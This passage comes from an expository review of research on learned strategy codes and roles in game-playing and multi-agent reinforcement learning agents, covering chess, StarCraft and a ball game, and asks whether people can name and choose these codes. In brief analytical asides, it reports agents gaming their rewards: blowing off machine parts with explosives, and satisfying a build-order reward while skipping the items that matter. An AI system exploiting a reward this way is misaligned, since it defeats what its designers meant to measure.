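| 3 | Contributed to the most goals, waited near the opponents' goal | Attack |

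Code 2 is clearly defensive on every measure. Codes 1 and 3 are harder to tell apart, since both describe a player who stays near the opponents' goal and shoots. The clearest difference is that code 3 scores more, which is a result rather than a way of playing. If the two codes were labelled "attack" and "attack successfully", a coach would always choose the second and learn nothing about when to use the first.

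The players also combined the codes sensibly. In one game, a player stayed on code 2 while the other two attacked with codes 1 and 3. In another, two players switched together from code 2 to code 3. At least one player was almost always defending. These patterns are good evidence that the higher-level policies used the differences between the codes.

The event counts are weaker evidence about what a code does by itself, because the higher-level policy chose when to use it. Suppose codes A and B each produce one steal for every 100 steps in which the opponents have the ball. If the higher-level policy uses A for 300 such steps and B for 50, A will get six times as many steals and look like the defensive code to anyone comparing totals. Similarly, code 3's goals may come from better finishing or from the higher-level policy choosing code 3 when a goal is already likely. Counting events per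 step in similar situations or assigning codes at random would separate the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues also plot the codes as points and take the large gaps between them as a sign that the codes differ. The plot uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, so some separation is guaranteed unless the codes behave identically. The directions themselves are more informative than the gaps, since they correspond to a tendency to shoot and a tendency to steal.

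Doubling the number of codes to eight mostly divided the existing categories more finely, and not every code had a distinct name. Codes 0, 3 and 6 all specialised in shots and rebounds, and codes 1 and 2 in steals. Code 4 moved back towards its own goal the most. Codes 5 and 7 get no description of their own. Code 0 scored the most goals and code 6 took the most shots, but a coach who asked for "attack" would still have three codes to choose from.

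HSD's results therefore differ across the three tests. Its training directly rewards decodability, but Yang and colleagues report event counts rather than the decoder's accuracy. At least one code has a convincing name, but the researchers chose it after seeing the statistics and didn't test whether it helps anyone else recognise or predict the play. One experiment is relevant to selectability.

### Fixing one player's code

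Yang and colleagues used the event counts to choose code 1 as the offensive skill and code 2 as the defensive one. They then made one of the three players use one of these codes for the whole game, while the other two players kept choosing their own.

| Team | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three choose freely | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| One player always defends | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| One player always attacks | 45% | 41% | 14% |

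The figures for wins and losses have margins of up to five points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the team keeps its performance when somebody holds a code fixed from outside, which matters because a coach couldn't use a setting that ruined the team.

The result doesn't show that the coach gets the effect they would expect from the name. Since the first goal ends the game, a permanent defender who makes goals rarer at both ends should also make draws more common, but the share of draws stayed at 15%. Some player was almost always defending anyway, so the fixed player may have taken over that job and freed the other two to attack. In that case, "defensive" could describe the player's behaviour accurately but still be a poor guide to what happens in the match.

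HSD teams also coped well with unfamiliar teammates. When simple scripted players replaced two of the three team members, the team won 52% of its games and lost 45%. A team without codes, trained by a standard method called QMIX, won 55% and lost 23% with its usual teammates, but won 45% and lost 51% with two scripted ones. A team that can play with scripted teammates could probably also play with a teammate stuck on one code, whatever that code meant.

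Yang and colleagues chose codes 1 and 2 by analyzing one policy, but their win rates cover five random seeds. The code numbers are arbitrary, so code 2 might be the defender in one trained team and a striker in the next. The paper doesn't say whether they checked which number was the defender in each team. If they didn't, some of the "defensive" players were doing something else.

A better test would hold each code fixed in turn and measure the behaviour its name refers to. Capobianco and colleagues did this for the styles they wrote for Horizon Forbidden West, a game in which a heroine fights animal-like machines. They requested 20 styles in 57,000 battles and recorded the kinds of damage the agent did. For most styles, the damage matched the request. When a script changed the requested weapon in the middle of a battle, the agent switched after 3.5 steps on average, or about 0.7 seconds.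 As they increased the weight on close combat, the share of battles won fell from nearly 100% to about 40%.

An agent can score well on such a test and still not behave as the style's name suggests. In one group of styles, the agent is meant to remove parts from the machines, and it did remove about twice as many as usual. But the reward counted a destroyed part as removed, so the agent learned to fire explosives that blew off several at once, rather than carefully picking off parts with arrows as a player might expect. When a code has no written reward, nobody has defined success, so whoever names the code also has to decide what to measure.

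### Ten chess players in one network

Zahavy and colleagues built AZ_db from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then simulates many continuations before the program moves. AZ_db adds a one-hot code with ten values to the network's input, so one network holds ten players. Readable styles were a by-product of this design, which was meant to make the program stronger by having a varied team find moves a single player misses.

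AZ_db has no discriminator. Training describes each position by a list of features φ, which records the square each piece stands on and which castling moves are still allowed. The average of φ over the games of player i is ψᵢ. For each player, the program finds the player j with the most similar average and pays a reward for being different from it:

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where d is the distance between the two averages and ℓ is the distance the designers want. Suppose player i has a bishop on the square g2 in 30% of positions and player j in 10%. Every position with a bishop on g2 then adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the product on the right, so player i has a reason to put it there even more often. As in DIAYN, a small accidental habit can grow into a convention. The factor in front limits the growth. It is 0.875 when the players are half the wanted distance apart, zero when they reach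 it, and negative beyond that, which pulls them back together. This reward is mixed with the ordinary one for winning, except for player 0, who plays only to win.

Codes learned with this kind of reward should be easier to name than DIAYN's. A code like "attack XOR left" would earn nothing, because each single feature has the same average under both values of the code, so d is zero. Two players can be far apart only if they differ in the averages of single features, and chess players have words for where a single piece stands. But averages ignore order and context, so the reward can't directly favour a plan such as "attack the king once it has castled".

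Several of the differences were easy to describe. Castling moves the king and a rook in the same turn, usually to bring the king to safety. Player 2 tended to castle early on the king's side, while player 3 castled later and occasionally on the queen's side. Player 4's right to castle also ended early, but the averages don't show whether it castled or just moved its king or a rook. Most players pushed the two central pawns, but player 5 preferred the fianchetto, which means moving the knight's pawn one square and placing the bishop behind it to control the long diagonal. Anyone who knows the term would know what to expect from player 5's opening.

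Other differences were much less striking. Rooks stayed on the board for 62% of the game with player 3 and about 60% with the others, a difference a spectator wouldn't notice. Zahavy and colleagues describe a distinctive habit for only four of the ten players. The other six may have habits too, but the average positions of their pieces didn't suggest obvious names.

To measure the variety more systematically, Zahavy and colleagues gave the ten players 3,233 positions from a standard encyclopaedia of openings and counted how many different moves they chose. With 400 simulations per move, the amount used in training, the players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position, so several players typically agreed. If ten players are equally likely, an observer starts with log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which one is playing. Seeing a move that half of them would choose removes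 only one bit, so the style only becomes visible over a series of moves.

The average was lower both with less search (1.26 moves with a single simulation) and with more (1.65 with 100,000). Zahavy and colleagues suggest that strong play may leave less room for variety, or that the players may have learned to differ specifically under training conditions. In either case, a person who selected a code and let the program search for much longer could expect to see less of that code's individual style, at least in the opening.

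It would also help to know how many different moves ten separately trained copies of AlphaZero would choose without a diversity reward. Zahavy and colleagues mention earlier research in which copies with different random seeds preferred different moves in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Some of the variety in AZ_db may therefore not come from the reward. They trained the full ten-player version only once, so it isn't clear whether a fianchetto player would appear again.

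### Choosing a player by its record

The codes proved useful in matches. Zahavy and colleagues played every player against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, with 500 random seeds for each. Player 0 finished 29.6 points ahead on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, which corresponds to scoring about 54% of the available points in matches. When the program could choose a different player for each opening, the advantage rose to 50.3 Elo points, or a score of about 57%.

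For each opening, the program chose a player by record rather than style, taking one of the ten with the best or nearly the best results in the other games from that position. A method with perfect hindsight would have gained 60.3 points, so choosing by record achieved much of the possible gain. Overall the ten players were nearly equal, with advantages between 21 and 30 points, but they were good at different openings, and Player 0, the best overall, was not the best in any single opening.

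This shows that a code can be worth selecting even if nobody can name it. A person could use the same table of results to pick the recommended player for the Blumenfeld Gambit and win more often. The codes are therefore selectable for someone who only wants to win, but the table doesn't help someone who wants a cautious game or an early attack.

A record also covers only the positions in it, so when a new opening comes up, the person is back to guessing. A good name would help with new positions too. Someone who knew that a player was strong in closed positions, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room, could choose it for a closed position that nobody had tested. Zahavy and colleagues found that the players had specialities, but didn't identify what the openings suited to each player had in common.

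### Names that chess already had

The labels "fianchetto" and "castles late" came easily because chess players had used them for centuries. AZ_db's design also favoured them, because its diversity reward measured piece placement and castling rights, and the researchers then looked for differences in the same two features. In the eight popular openings they examined, every move the AZ_db players chose was one that grandmasters also play, though some were rare. Human categories also shaped the findings in the ball game, but they came in after training, when Yang and colleagues chose events that sports analysts already count. A code that mainly affected shots and steals was bound to look meaningful.

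Using familiar terms is reasonable if the goal is to help people choose, but it can't reveal how much of the behaviour the terms leave out, because an analyst who starts with a list of known patterns will find those patterns. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for AlphaZero. People had studied its games and noticed, for example, that it tended to advance pawns at the edge of the board. Schut and colleagues object that this "still analyses M through the lens of H", where M stands for what the machine represents and H for what humans do.

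A network can also find its own groups without the list. Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas (2025), in *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS*, trained a network to compress raw recordings of a small strategy game and then reconstruct them. No expert told it which features to look at, but recordings of different game-playing programs ended up in different regions of the compressed space. This reduces the influence of human categories but leaves the groups unnamed, so somebody still has to watch the games and say what the programs in each region have in common.

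Schut and colleagues found a way to teach such patterns without naming them. They searched AlphaZero's internal values for directions linked to its plans, kept those missing from human games, and checked that another program could learn from them. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated each one. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four got better at finding its choices in new ones.

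These patterns are not strategy codes, since nobody can set them to change how AlphaZero plays, and four of the best players in the world are not typical users. But the experiment suggests that people can learn what a code does even if it has no name. A coach might learn to recognise the effect of code 3 from a dozen well-chosen clips before being able to describe it. We would need a prediction test to find out whether this works for people who aren't grandmasters.

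A familiar name can also suggest a more distinctive style than the policy has. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a chess model, each on the games of one grandmaster, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. They then combined the five strongest, using a network to decide which of them should contribute to each move. Here the names existed before training, and any chess fan would have an idea of what "play like Carlsen" means. But Frisoni and colleagues point out that the styles of elite players largely overlap, and that methods for identifying players by their moves have worked only on large groups of amateurs.

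They therefore trained comparison copies on the same pool of games, assigned at random, so that each copy learned from a mixture of grandmasters and its name meant nothing. If the system switched between these copies as decisively as between the real ones, the grandmasters' names would explain little. The same kind of test would be just as useful for discovered codes. With HSD or AZ_db, one could shuffle the code labels on the recorded games and show the resulting event counts and piece maps to somebody who doesn't know about the shuffling. If that person still found a "defender" or a "fianchetto player", the original names would be much less credible.

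## Are learned role embeddings roles that people would name?

HSD and AZ_db each have a short list of codes, so an analyst can collect everything a player did under code 2 and try to name it. ROMA, which Wang and colleagues built for StarCraft battles, has no such list. It gives each unit its own role embedding, a vector of three numbers that can change at every time step. The researchers chose the word "role" before they trained anything, so the word isn't evidence that the vectors match roles people would recognize, such as a goalkeeper, a medic or a scout.

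### How ROMA computes a role

At each time step, a network called the role encoder turns what a unit observes, such as its position and health, into a bell-shaped distribution. The unit's role is a point drawn at random from that distribution. The role sets some of the weights of a second network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. This second network gives each possible action a value, and the unit takes the action with the highest one.

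The units share all their networks, so two units with the same role react to the same situation in the same way. Units with similar roles can therefore learn from each other's experience, which is the main purpose of the design.

Training adds two losses, which are quantities it tries to make small, to the usual one for winning. The first ties a unit's role to its history. A network called the trajectory encoder guesses the role from the unit's past observations and actions, and the loss is the average of

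KL( p(ρ|o) ‖ q(ρ|τ,o) ).

Here p(ρ|o) is the distribution over roles ρ that the role encoder gives for the current observation o, and q(ρ|τ,o) is the guess based on the history τ and o. The KL divergence measures how far the guess is from the encoder's distribution and is zero if they match.

Wang and colleagues derive this loss from the mutual information between role and history given the current observation, and they call the resulting roles identifiable. However, the role depends only on the current observation and on chance. Once the observation is known, the history adds no information about the role, so this mutual information is zero whatever the networks learn. In practice, the loss favours roles that can be predicted from a unit's past. A role encoder that gave every unit the same role forever would make the loss zero. DIAYN's reward, by contrast, is zero when the discriminator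 can't tell the codes apart.

The differences between roles have to come from the other loss, which compares the units in pairs. For units i and j, one number measures how well i's role fits j's history. Another network compares the two histories and outputs a dissimilarity. Both numbers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the loss rises if they add up to less than 1 or if the dissimilarities are large overall. A fit of 0.9 needs a dissimilarity of only 0.1, while a fit of 0.2 needs 0.8, which adds more to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the units form a few groups, with similar roles inside each group and different behaviour between groups.

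The network that outputs d learns what counts as different behaviour only from this loss, so it may treat two histories as dissimilar because of a detail that a spectator wouldn't notice.

### A code whose meaning shifts during the battle

Wang and colleagues plot the roles of ten Marines, soldiers who shoot from a distance, at several moments of a battle against eleven enemy Marines.

| Time step | What separates the roles | What the Marines do |
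|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position | Form an arc so that as many as possible can shoot at the enemy's front line |
| 8 | Remaining health | The healthiest go forward and draw fire, while the others move back and keep shooting |
| 19 | Remaining health, and for some units position | Protect dying units and take turns at the front |

Each row is easy to describe with a name like "left wing" or "shield", but a name for the first row doesn't fit the second. When a footballer moves from defence to attack, the player's role changes but the word "defender" keeps its meaning. In ROMA, by contrast, what the vector distinguishes seems to change as well.

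A simple formula can produce this pattern. Suppose the role were a single number,

ρ = x + 10h,

where x is the Marine's position from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right) and h is its health from 0 to 1. At the start all the Marines have full health, so their roles run from 9 to 11 and put them in order from left to right. Later, when health ranges from 0.2 to 1, the roles run from 1 to 11, and most of the differences come from health. A role of 9 belongs to an unhurt Marine on the far left at the start, but later it can also belong to a slightly wounded one in the centre. The formula stays the same throughout, yet no single name fits the value 9.

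ROMA's encoder is more complicated than this, and a few snapshots can't show whether it reuses the same region of the space for different purposes. Roles based on position and roles based on health might occupy separate regions, each with its own name. To find out, one could collect every moment in many battles when a unit's role fell in a given region, and check what those units had in common. One could also give a wounded Marine the healthiest Marine's role and see whether it goes forward. The paper reports neither test.

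On another map, six Stalkers and four Zealots face thirty Zerglings and ten Banelings, which explode and damage everything nearby. ROMA's team sacrifices two Zealots, numbers 9 and 7, sending them forward one at a time while the rest stay clear of the explosions. When Zealot 9 goes forward, its role embedding is far from all the others, and "bait" would be a good name for its role. The name would apply to that region of the embedding space if Zealot 7's embedding also moved there on its turn, but the plot shows only Zealot 9's turn.

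In all these examples the researchers chose the moments, already knew how the battle went, and wrote the descriptions themselves. A single distant point on a plot fits "bait", but it would fit "scout" just as well if the unit had gone scouting. A fairer test would be to show the plots to somebody who hadn't seen the battle and ask what each unit was about to do.

### When the role is just the unit type

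ROMA's clearest role groups appear on the MMM2 map, where one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines fight a larger army. After 6 million training steps, the role embedding of the Medivac, which can heal other units, had moved away from the others, and the team had started to win. The Marauders and Marines separated over the next 4 million steps, and the win rate rose further. Without the two extra loss terms, the team never won a game.

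At the end of training, the learned dissimilarity was about 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. Anybody could name these groups because the game already has names for them, but for the same reason the names add little. Calling seven Marines with nearly the same role "Marine" doesn't help a coach predict which will go forward and which will hang back. The separation is still an achievement for the training method, since nobody specified that the Medivac should behave differently. But to be useful as the name of a strategy, a role would have to distinguish, for example, a Medivac that follows the front line from one that waits behind it.

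*Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, 2026) used the same three unit types but named the roles before training. Marines became "Strike", Marauders "Vanguard" and Medivacs "Support", and each unit received its own label and those of its teammates. Hong then wrote down four predictions from what the names imply, including that Strike units would give more weight to information about Support than about Vanguard. Across five training runs, three predictions held and the fourth ended in a tie.

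But the support for that prediction was weak. Strike units gave Support an average weight of 0.53 and Vanguard 0.47, and the order was as predicted in four of the five runs. An earlier analysis of only three runs had suggested the opposite. When Hong removed one component of the network, Strike units gave Vanguard 0.75 and Support 0.25. The labels were the same every time, so naming a role in advance didn't determine how the network would use it. Hong measured weights inside the network and didn't test whether a person who reads "Support" can predict what a Medivac will do. Still, stating predictions before looking at the results makes it possible to find that a name is wrong, and the descriptions of ROMA's plots were never tested in this way.

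### Roles as lists of permitted actions

Two of ROMA's designers soon tried a different kind of role. In *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), a role is a list of actions that a unit may take.

1. During the first 50,000 time steps, a network learns to represent each action by 20 numbers. The numbers must help predict what the unit will observe next and what reward the team will get, so actions with similar effects end up with similar numbers.
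2. A clustering algorithm sorts the actions into groups, usually three if the enemies are all of one type and five if they are of several. Each group becomes the list for one role. Actions that fit nowhere go on every list, and the lists then stay fixed for the rest of training.
3. A selector network gives each unit a role and reconsiders the choice every few time steps, five on most maps.
4. Until then, the unit can only take actions on its list, and a separate policy for each role chooses among them.

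On a map called corridor, six Zealots fight 24 Zerglings. Each Zealot has 30 possible actions: it can move in four directions, stop, do nothing or attack any one of the 24 enemies. RODE sorted the main actions into three groups with obvious names, which are "advance" (moving north or east, towards the enemy), "retreat" (moving south or west, away from it) and "attack". On a map with two types of enemy, RODE put attacks on Stalkers and attacks on Zealots in separate groups. Wang, Gupta and colleagues report that the groups stay similar when they repeat the training with a different random seed. If so, somebody who had named the groups once could probably recognise them in the next trained team.

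A list of actions is easier to read than a vector because the people who built the game's interface had already named every action. Readers can also use the list to rule out what a unit will do, which they can't do with ROMA's three numbers. For example, a unit whose list contains only attacks can't retreat until the selector gives it a new role.

A list is also easier to override. A person could take over from the selector and assign "retreat" to a wounded unit, or protect Stalkers by deleting the attacks on them from a list. There is no obvious way to delete "attack Stalkers" from a vector. Nobody tested this with people, and a role could work badly in situations where the selector never used it. But the roles did transfer to larger maps. When the researchers moved the team there from the corridor map, they added the attack on each new enemy to the list containing old attacks with similar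 effects. Without further training of its policies, the team still won half its games on a map with three times as many units.

However, the lists don't show the purpose of an action. To win on corridor, the Zealots have to avoid being surrounded. In the battle that Wang, Gupta and colleagues describe, they first move to the edges of the map. One Zealot draws most of the enemies away and dies, leaving the others fewer to fight. The survivors then alternate between attacking and retreating, so that they fight only part of the enemy force at a time. A spectator would call the first Zealot a decoy, but there is no "decoy" list. That Zealot uses the same moves as its teammates, and "retreat" may mean that a unit is fleeing, luring an enemy or going around an obstacle.

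Even "towards the enemy" is reliable only while the enemy is in its usual position. If some Zerglings got past the Zealots, moving north or east would lead away from them, but the list would be the same.

The role numbers don't indicate what the roles do. In the case study, role 2 takes the Zealots to the edges at the start and role 0 is the retreat, but a few paragraphs later the numbers are swapped. This is presumably a slip, and it would have been much harder to make if the roles had been called "advance" and "retreat".

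### Roles that should predict the future

Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) argue in *R3DM* that methods such as ROMA and RODE base a unit's role too heavily on its past. For example, two drones that have to put out two fires may get the same role and fly to the same fire because they have seen much the same thing. A role should therefore affect what happens next.

R3DM first sorts the units' histories into groups and gives units in the same group similar role embeddings, each with 64 numbers. The researchers choose the number of groups in advance, usually three. R3DM then uses two networks to predict what a unit will observe next, only one of which receives the unit's role. The team earns extra reward when the role improves the prediction and when it makes the unit's choice of actions differ from the average across roles.

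This comes close to the prediction test for names, but in R3DM a network makes the predictions, and only one time step ahead. A word like "decoy" is useful because it lets a person foresee a whole manoeuvre. When the R3DM network predicted five or ten steps ahead, the team played worse, probably because the prediction errors accumulated.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the roles with a battle between mixed teams of Stalkers and Zealots. By step 20, one of R3DM's Stalkers has lured three enemy Zealots away, and its teammates have split into two groups to attack the weakened main force. "Decoy" is again the natural name for that Stalker's role. The older method that R3DM builds on sends every unit at the enemy together, and its team loses. The researchers plotted the 64-number embeddings using t-SNE, which keeps similar vectors close together but gives no meaning to the axes. The plots show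 that the roles form groups in this battle, but not whether a Stalker in the same group would act as a decoy in the next one.

The number of roles is also hard to settle. In the same setting, Goel and colleagues tried two to eight roles and found no measurable difference in final performance, although the agents learned fastest with three. A coach therefore can't use win rates to decide whether this battle has three roles that need names or eight.

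In Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CORD*, the aim is a team that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. A central controller receives every unit's observations and assigns the roles, which again come from bell-shaped distributions. One reward makes a unit's role depend on what its teammates are doing. Another makes the roles differ. For each pair of units, the program computes

a = e^(−d),

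where d is the distance between their role distributions. It arranges these values in a table and uses the table's determinant as the reward. For two units the determinant is 1 − a². If their roles are identical, d is 0 and a is 1, so the reward is zero. If d is 2, a is about 0.14 and the reward is about 0.98.

In a larger team, the determinant falls to zero as soon as any two units have identical roles, even if all the others differ. But it's useful for human players to share a role and its name, as the two centre-backs in a football team do. Matsuyama and colleagues themselves suspect that too much diversity explains why CORD did less well on maps where all or most of the units were the same type.

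CORD was tested with new team sizes and with unfamiliar teammates, and it had the best win rate in 8 of 12 StarCraft tests. With new team sizes, it won between 29% and 71% of its games, while the version of ROMA used for comparison won only 4% to 6%. Training already involved teams of several sizes, so ROMA may have learned poorly from the start, and its low win rate isn't clear evidence that its roles lose their meaning in a new team. Still, a name learned from one of ROMA's fixed teams might be of little use in another team.

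The CORD paper reports rewards and win rates but doesn't plot or describe individual roles. A controller that observes the whole battle is in much the same position as a human coach, but a coach who replaced it would have to send vectors that nobody has named. None of these studies, from ROMA to Hong's, reports asking a person to name a role or to choose one during play. Work on teams of language models hasn't changed this, since the role names in *ExRole* (2026) are also interpretations of clusters that a network found.

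### How much role-taking did the battles need?

Most of the examples above come from the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each map always starts with the same units in the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much units in the original challenge have to react to what happens. They trained teams in which each unit received only its own number and the time step. Such a unit can't observe its health, its teammates or the enemy, so it can only learn a fixed sequence of actions.

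Scripted teams did surprisingly well on many maps, including MMM2 and a map with 27 Marines against 30, though teams with normal observations did much better on those two. Wang and colleagues use both maps to illustrate ROMA's roles. No scripted team learned to play well on four maps, including corridor and the map with mixed teams of Stalkers and Zealots, where RODE's and R3DM's decoys appeared.

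A script can still divide the work, for example by sending unit 9 forward at step 12 as bait. But the script picks unit 9 by its number, whereas people usually think of a role as something another unit could take over. On MMM2, the only Medivac has the same number in every battle, so nobody can tell from its separate role embedding whether the network has learned the job of a healer or a fixed part for that unit.

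This criticism applies more to the battles than to ROMA. ROMA's encoder receives real observations and responds to them, as its grouping of the Marines by health shows. But when battles are nearly identical, a role name based on one will usually fit the next, so the name will seem more reliable than it is.

SMACv2, the new benchmark, chooses unit types and starting positions at random, which makes scripts useless. The scripted team failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps. SMACv2 would therefore be a much better place to check whether a "decoy" role still produces decoys when different units start in different places. Goel and colleagues measured R3DM's win rates on SMACv2, but they illustrate its roles with a battle from the original benchmark.

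### The designers' reply

Researchers designed these methods to improve learning, not to give people a set of roles to choose from. Wang and colleagues added ROMA's identifiability loss because roles that follow every change in a unit's observations may change too quickly for the team to learn well. The loss made training more stable on the map with ten Marines, but by itself it improved results only slightly, and the loss that separates the roles mattered more. Similarly, RODE's lists reduce the number of actions each unit has to explore. Roles that reflect position at one moment and health at the next may help a team in battle, even if that makes them impossible to name.

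This is a good defence of the training methods, but the papers also make claims about what the roles mean. Wang and colleagues write that ROMA's roles correspond clearly to "automatically detected sub-tasks", and Wang, Gupta and colleagues ask in the RODE paper whether the selector can learn "interpretable high-level cooperative behaviors". Higher win rates don't show that the roles are interpretable, because the two losses could be essential for winning on MMM2 even if every description of a role were wrong.

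Wang, Gupta and colleagues found that on the three hardest maps, roles made of actions with similar effects worked much better than roles made of random actions, which did no better than having no roles. Grouping actions by effect therefore helped the team learn difficult battles. It also lets a person read a role as "attack Stalkers", so the reply doesn't imply that readable roles make a team weaker. On the easy maps, RODE usually needed more training than its rivals.

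## What does a code gain and lose when it is taken from human replays?

The role numbers in ROMA and RODE acquired meaning only through training. AlphaStar's code, which Vinyals and colleagues call the statistic z, has a meaning before training because each value comes from a replay, a recording of a game played by a person.

### What the statistic contains

Each z has two parts. The build order lists the first 20 buildings and units that a player constructed. The cumulative statistics record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. Vinyals and colleagues extracted both from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%.

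AlphaStar first learned by imitation. Its network received the state of a human game and the z of the player it was imitating, and learned to predict that player's next action. In 10% of cases the program replaced z with zeros, so the network also learned to play without a code.

Reinforcement learning came next, with many versions of the agent playing one another in a "league". The main agents, which would later face people, either played freely or received a z drawn at random from the human data. When they received a z, they could earn "pseudo-rewards" for building what it specified, in addition to the usual reward for winning.

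The build-order pseudo-reward depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into another. The following example is for the Protoss, one of the game's three "races", each with its own buildings and units.

| Position | Target build order | Executed build order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway | Gateway |
| 2 | Assimilator | Assimilator |
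| 3 | Assimilator | Gateway |
| 4 | Gateway | Cybernetics Core |
| 5 | Cybernetics Core | Robotics Facility |
| 6 | Stargate | Stargate |

The agent left out the second Assimilator, which collects gas, and added a Robotics Facility. Turning the target list into the executed one takes one deletion and one insertion, so the edit distance is 2. The Hamming distance, which compares the lists position by position, is 3 because the missing Assimilator moved the next two items up. Hamming distance suits the cumulative statistics, where each position always stands for the same unit, building or upgrade.

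Each type of pseudo-reward is active only 25% of the time. If the pseudo-rewards for the two distances are activated independently, neither is active about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and the agent then loses no pseudo-reward by ignoring z.

Vinyals and colleagues did this to help the agent learn strategies it would otherwise give up on, though it would be an odd way to build a menu for users. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so ordinary training discourages it from trying again. It is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. A z from a human game with aircraft gives it a reason to keep practising. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's own account of the project, says that the code helped to preserve high-level strategies, and that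 AlphaStar had no particular opening to follow when it played people on the official server.

### From a build order to a plan

People can read a build order item by item because the game already has a name for every item. They can also edit it, for example by replacing the Stargate with a Robotics Facility, and know what they have asked for.

Players also infer plans from such lists. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later agent, ROA-Star, that uses the same kind of code, and includes several build orders. One contains a Dark Shrine followed by two Dark Templar, soldiers that an opponent can't see without detectors, so anyone who knows the game would expect a surprise attack.

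The list of buildings doesn't include the attack, though, and it can't state the units' purpose as a sentence could. The Dark Templar could raid the opponent's workers or guard their own base, and the list doesn't specify when they should set out or what would make them turn back. A player who reads "early rush" into a row of cheap soldiers is relying on what people usually do with them, but an agent that has spent weeks playing against other programs may have found another use for them.

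Some names also depend on where a player builds. Vinyals and colleagues give the cannon rush as an example of a strategy. A Photon Cannon is a fixed tower that normally defends its owner's base, but in a cannon rush the player builds cannons next to the opponent's base. The build order "Forge, Photon Cannon, Photon Cannon" fits both uses. Similarly, Huang and colleagues call one build order "Proxy Stargate". "Proxy" means that the player puts a building outside their own base, often close to the opponent, but the printed list doesn't include locations.

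A build order describes well what an agent should produce, and a player can often guess the plan from it. To test prediction, researchers would have to ask players what the agent will do with its army five minutes later.

### What the ablations measured

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. Vinyals and colleagues ran one on AlphaStar's uses of human data, using a shorter version of the training, one map and only Protoss players. The scores are Elo ratings, with zero set to the rating of a program that never acts.

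| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from that network's play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's own "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Imitation and the penalty accounted for most of the improvement, and z added another 140 points.

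This is good evidence that z made the agent stronger in that setting, but it's less clear how far the gain would carry over to other opponents. The test opponents included 17 agents that Vinyals and colleagues had trained to follow particular human strategies, and an agent that has practised many human build orders should be well prepared for those.

The evidence about diversity is less direct. The imitating agent could build every unit in the game, and the mix of units that the Protoss agents built changed during league training. But the ablation compares ratings, so it doesn't show how many strategies the agent would have kept without z. Neither the ablation nor ROMA's win rates test whether people understand the codes.

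### When the code stops making a difference

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt much of AlphaStar with far less computing power. Their agent plays only the Zerg race against other Zerg players and learned from 309,571 replays. Its z also stores the coordinates of each item in the build order, so it can distinguish a building near the opponent from one at home.

During imitation, the agent's build orders came closer to those in z. During reinforcement learning they moved away, even though the agent was sometimes rewarded for following z and also had an incentive to stay close to the imitating network early in each match. In the end, Han and colleagues found that giving the main agent a different z didn't change its strategy much.

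A person could still read each z but could no longer use it to predict how the agent would play, and a discriminator would have had little evidence in the agent's play for identifying z. Human data had given the codes a meaning at the start of training, but the reward for winning then gradually weakened their effect on play. A reward like DIAYN's would have kept the codes distinguishable but would not have preserved their original meanings.

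Han and colleagues tried to stop the drift by keeping all the rewards for following z active in every game. Over two days of training, the distance from the human build orders mostly stopped growing, but the agent improved far more slowly, so they went back to activating the rewards 25% of the time. That choice is sensible for a system meant to win, but someone who wanted a selectable code might prefer the weaker agent that does what the code specifies.

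The league as a whole also became less varied. Han and colleagues ran a copy of AlphaStar's league for five days and counted the units. By the end, the agents mostly built Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers, and the other Zerg units had gradually disappeared. They found a similar pattern in AlphaStar's own games against people, where it built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens when both sides were Zerg.

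These counts are weaker evidence about AlphaStar's codes than they may seem. Han and colleagues couldn't tell from the AlphaStar paper how AlphaStar had used z in those games, but according to DeepMind the network wasn't following any particular opening. The games therefore show what AlphaStar did by default, and it might have built other units if given another z. Han and colleagues also suggest that the best way to play Zerg against Zerg may not require much variety. A revised version of *TStarBot-X* no longer lists the weakening of z among the league's problems, but it still says that these matches offer few chances to discover new strategies. The loss of z's influence may be specific to this race and amount of training.

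### Following most of the list

In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for the third race, the Terrans, with codes from human games. Their main agent followed a given code, z, only "partially". They suspect that it had too little data on each code, since there were hundreds.

Huang and colleagues likewise warn that ROA-Star's main agent may not play the way its z specifies. If the agent keeps losing with a certain z, the plan may be bad, or the agent may be failing to carry out a good one. A table of results like the one for AZ_db's ten chess players would not distinguish these cases. Huang and colleagues therefore keep running averages, for each z, of the agent's win rate and of the edit distance between the requested and executed build orders.

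They also found that agents can exploit the reward based on edit distance, by producing the common soldiers in a build order and skipping the items that matter most. One of their printed build orders shows how cheap this is. It has 16 items:

1. Gateway
2. Assimilator
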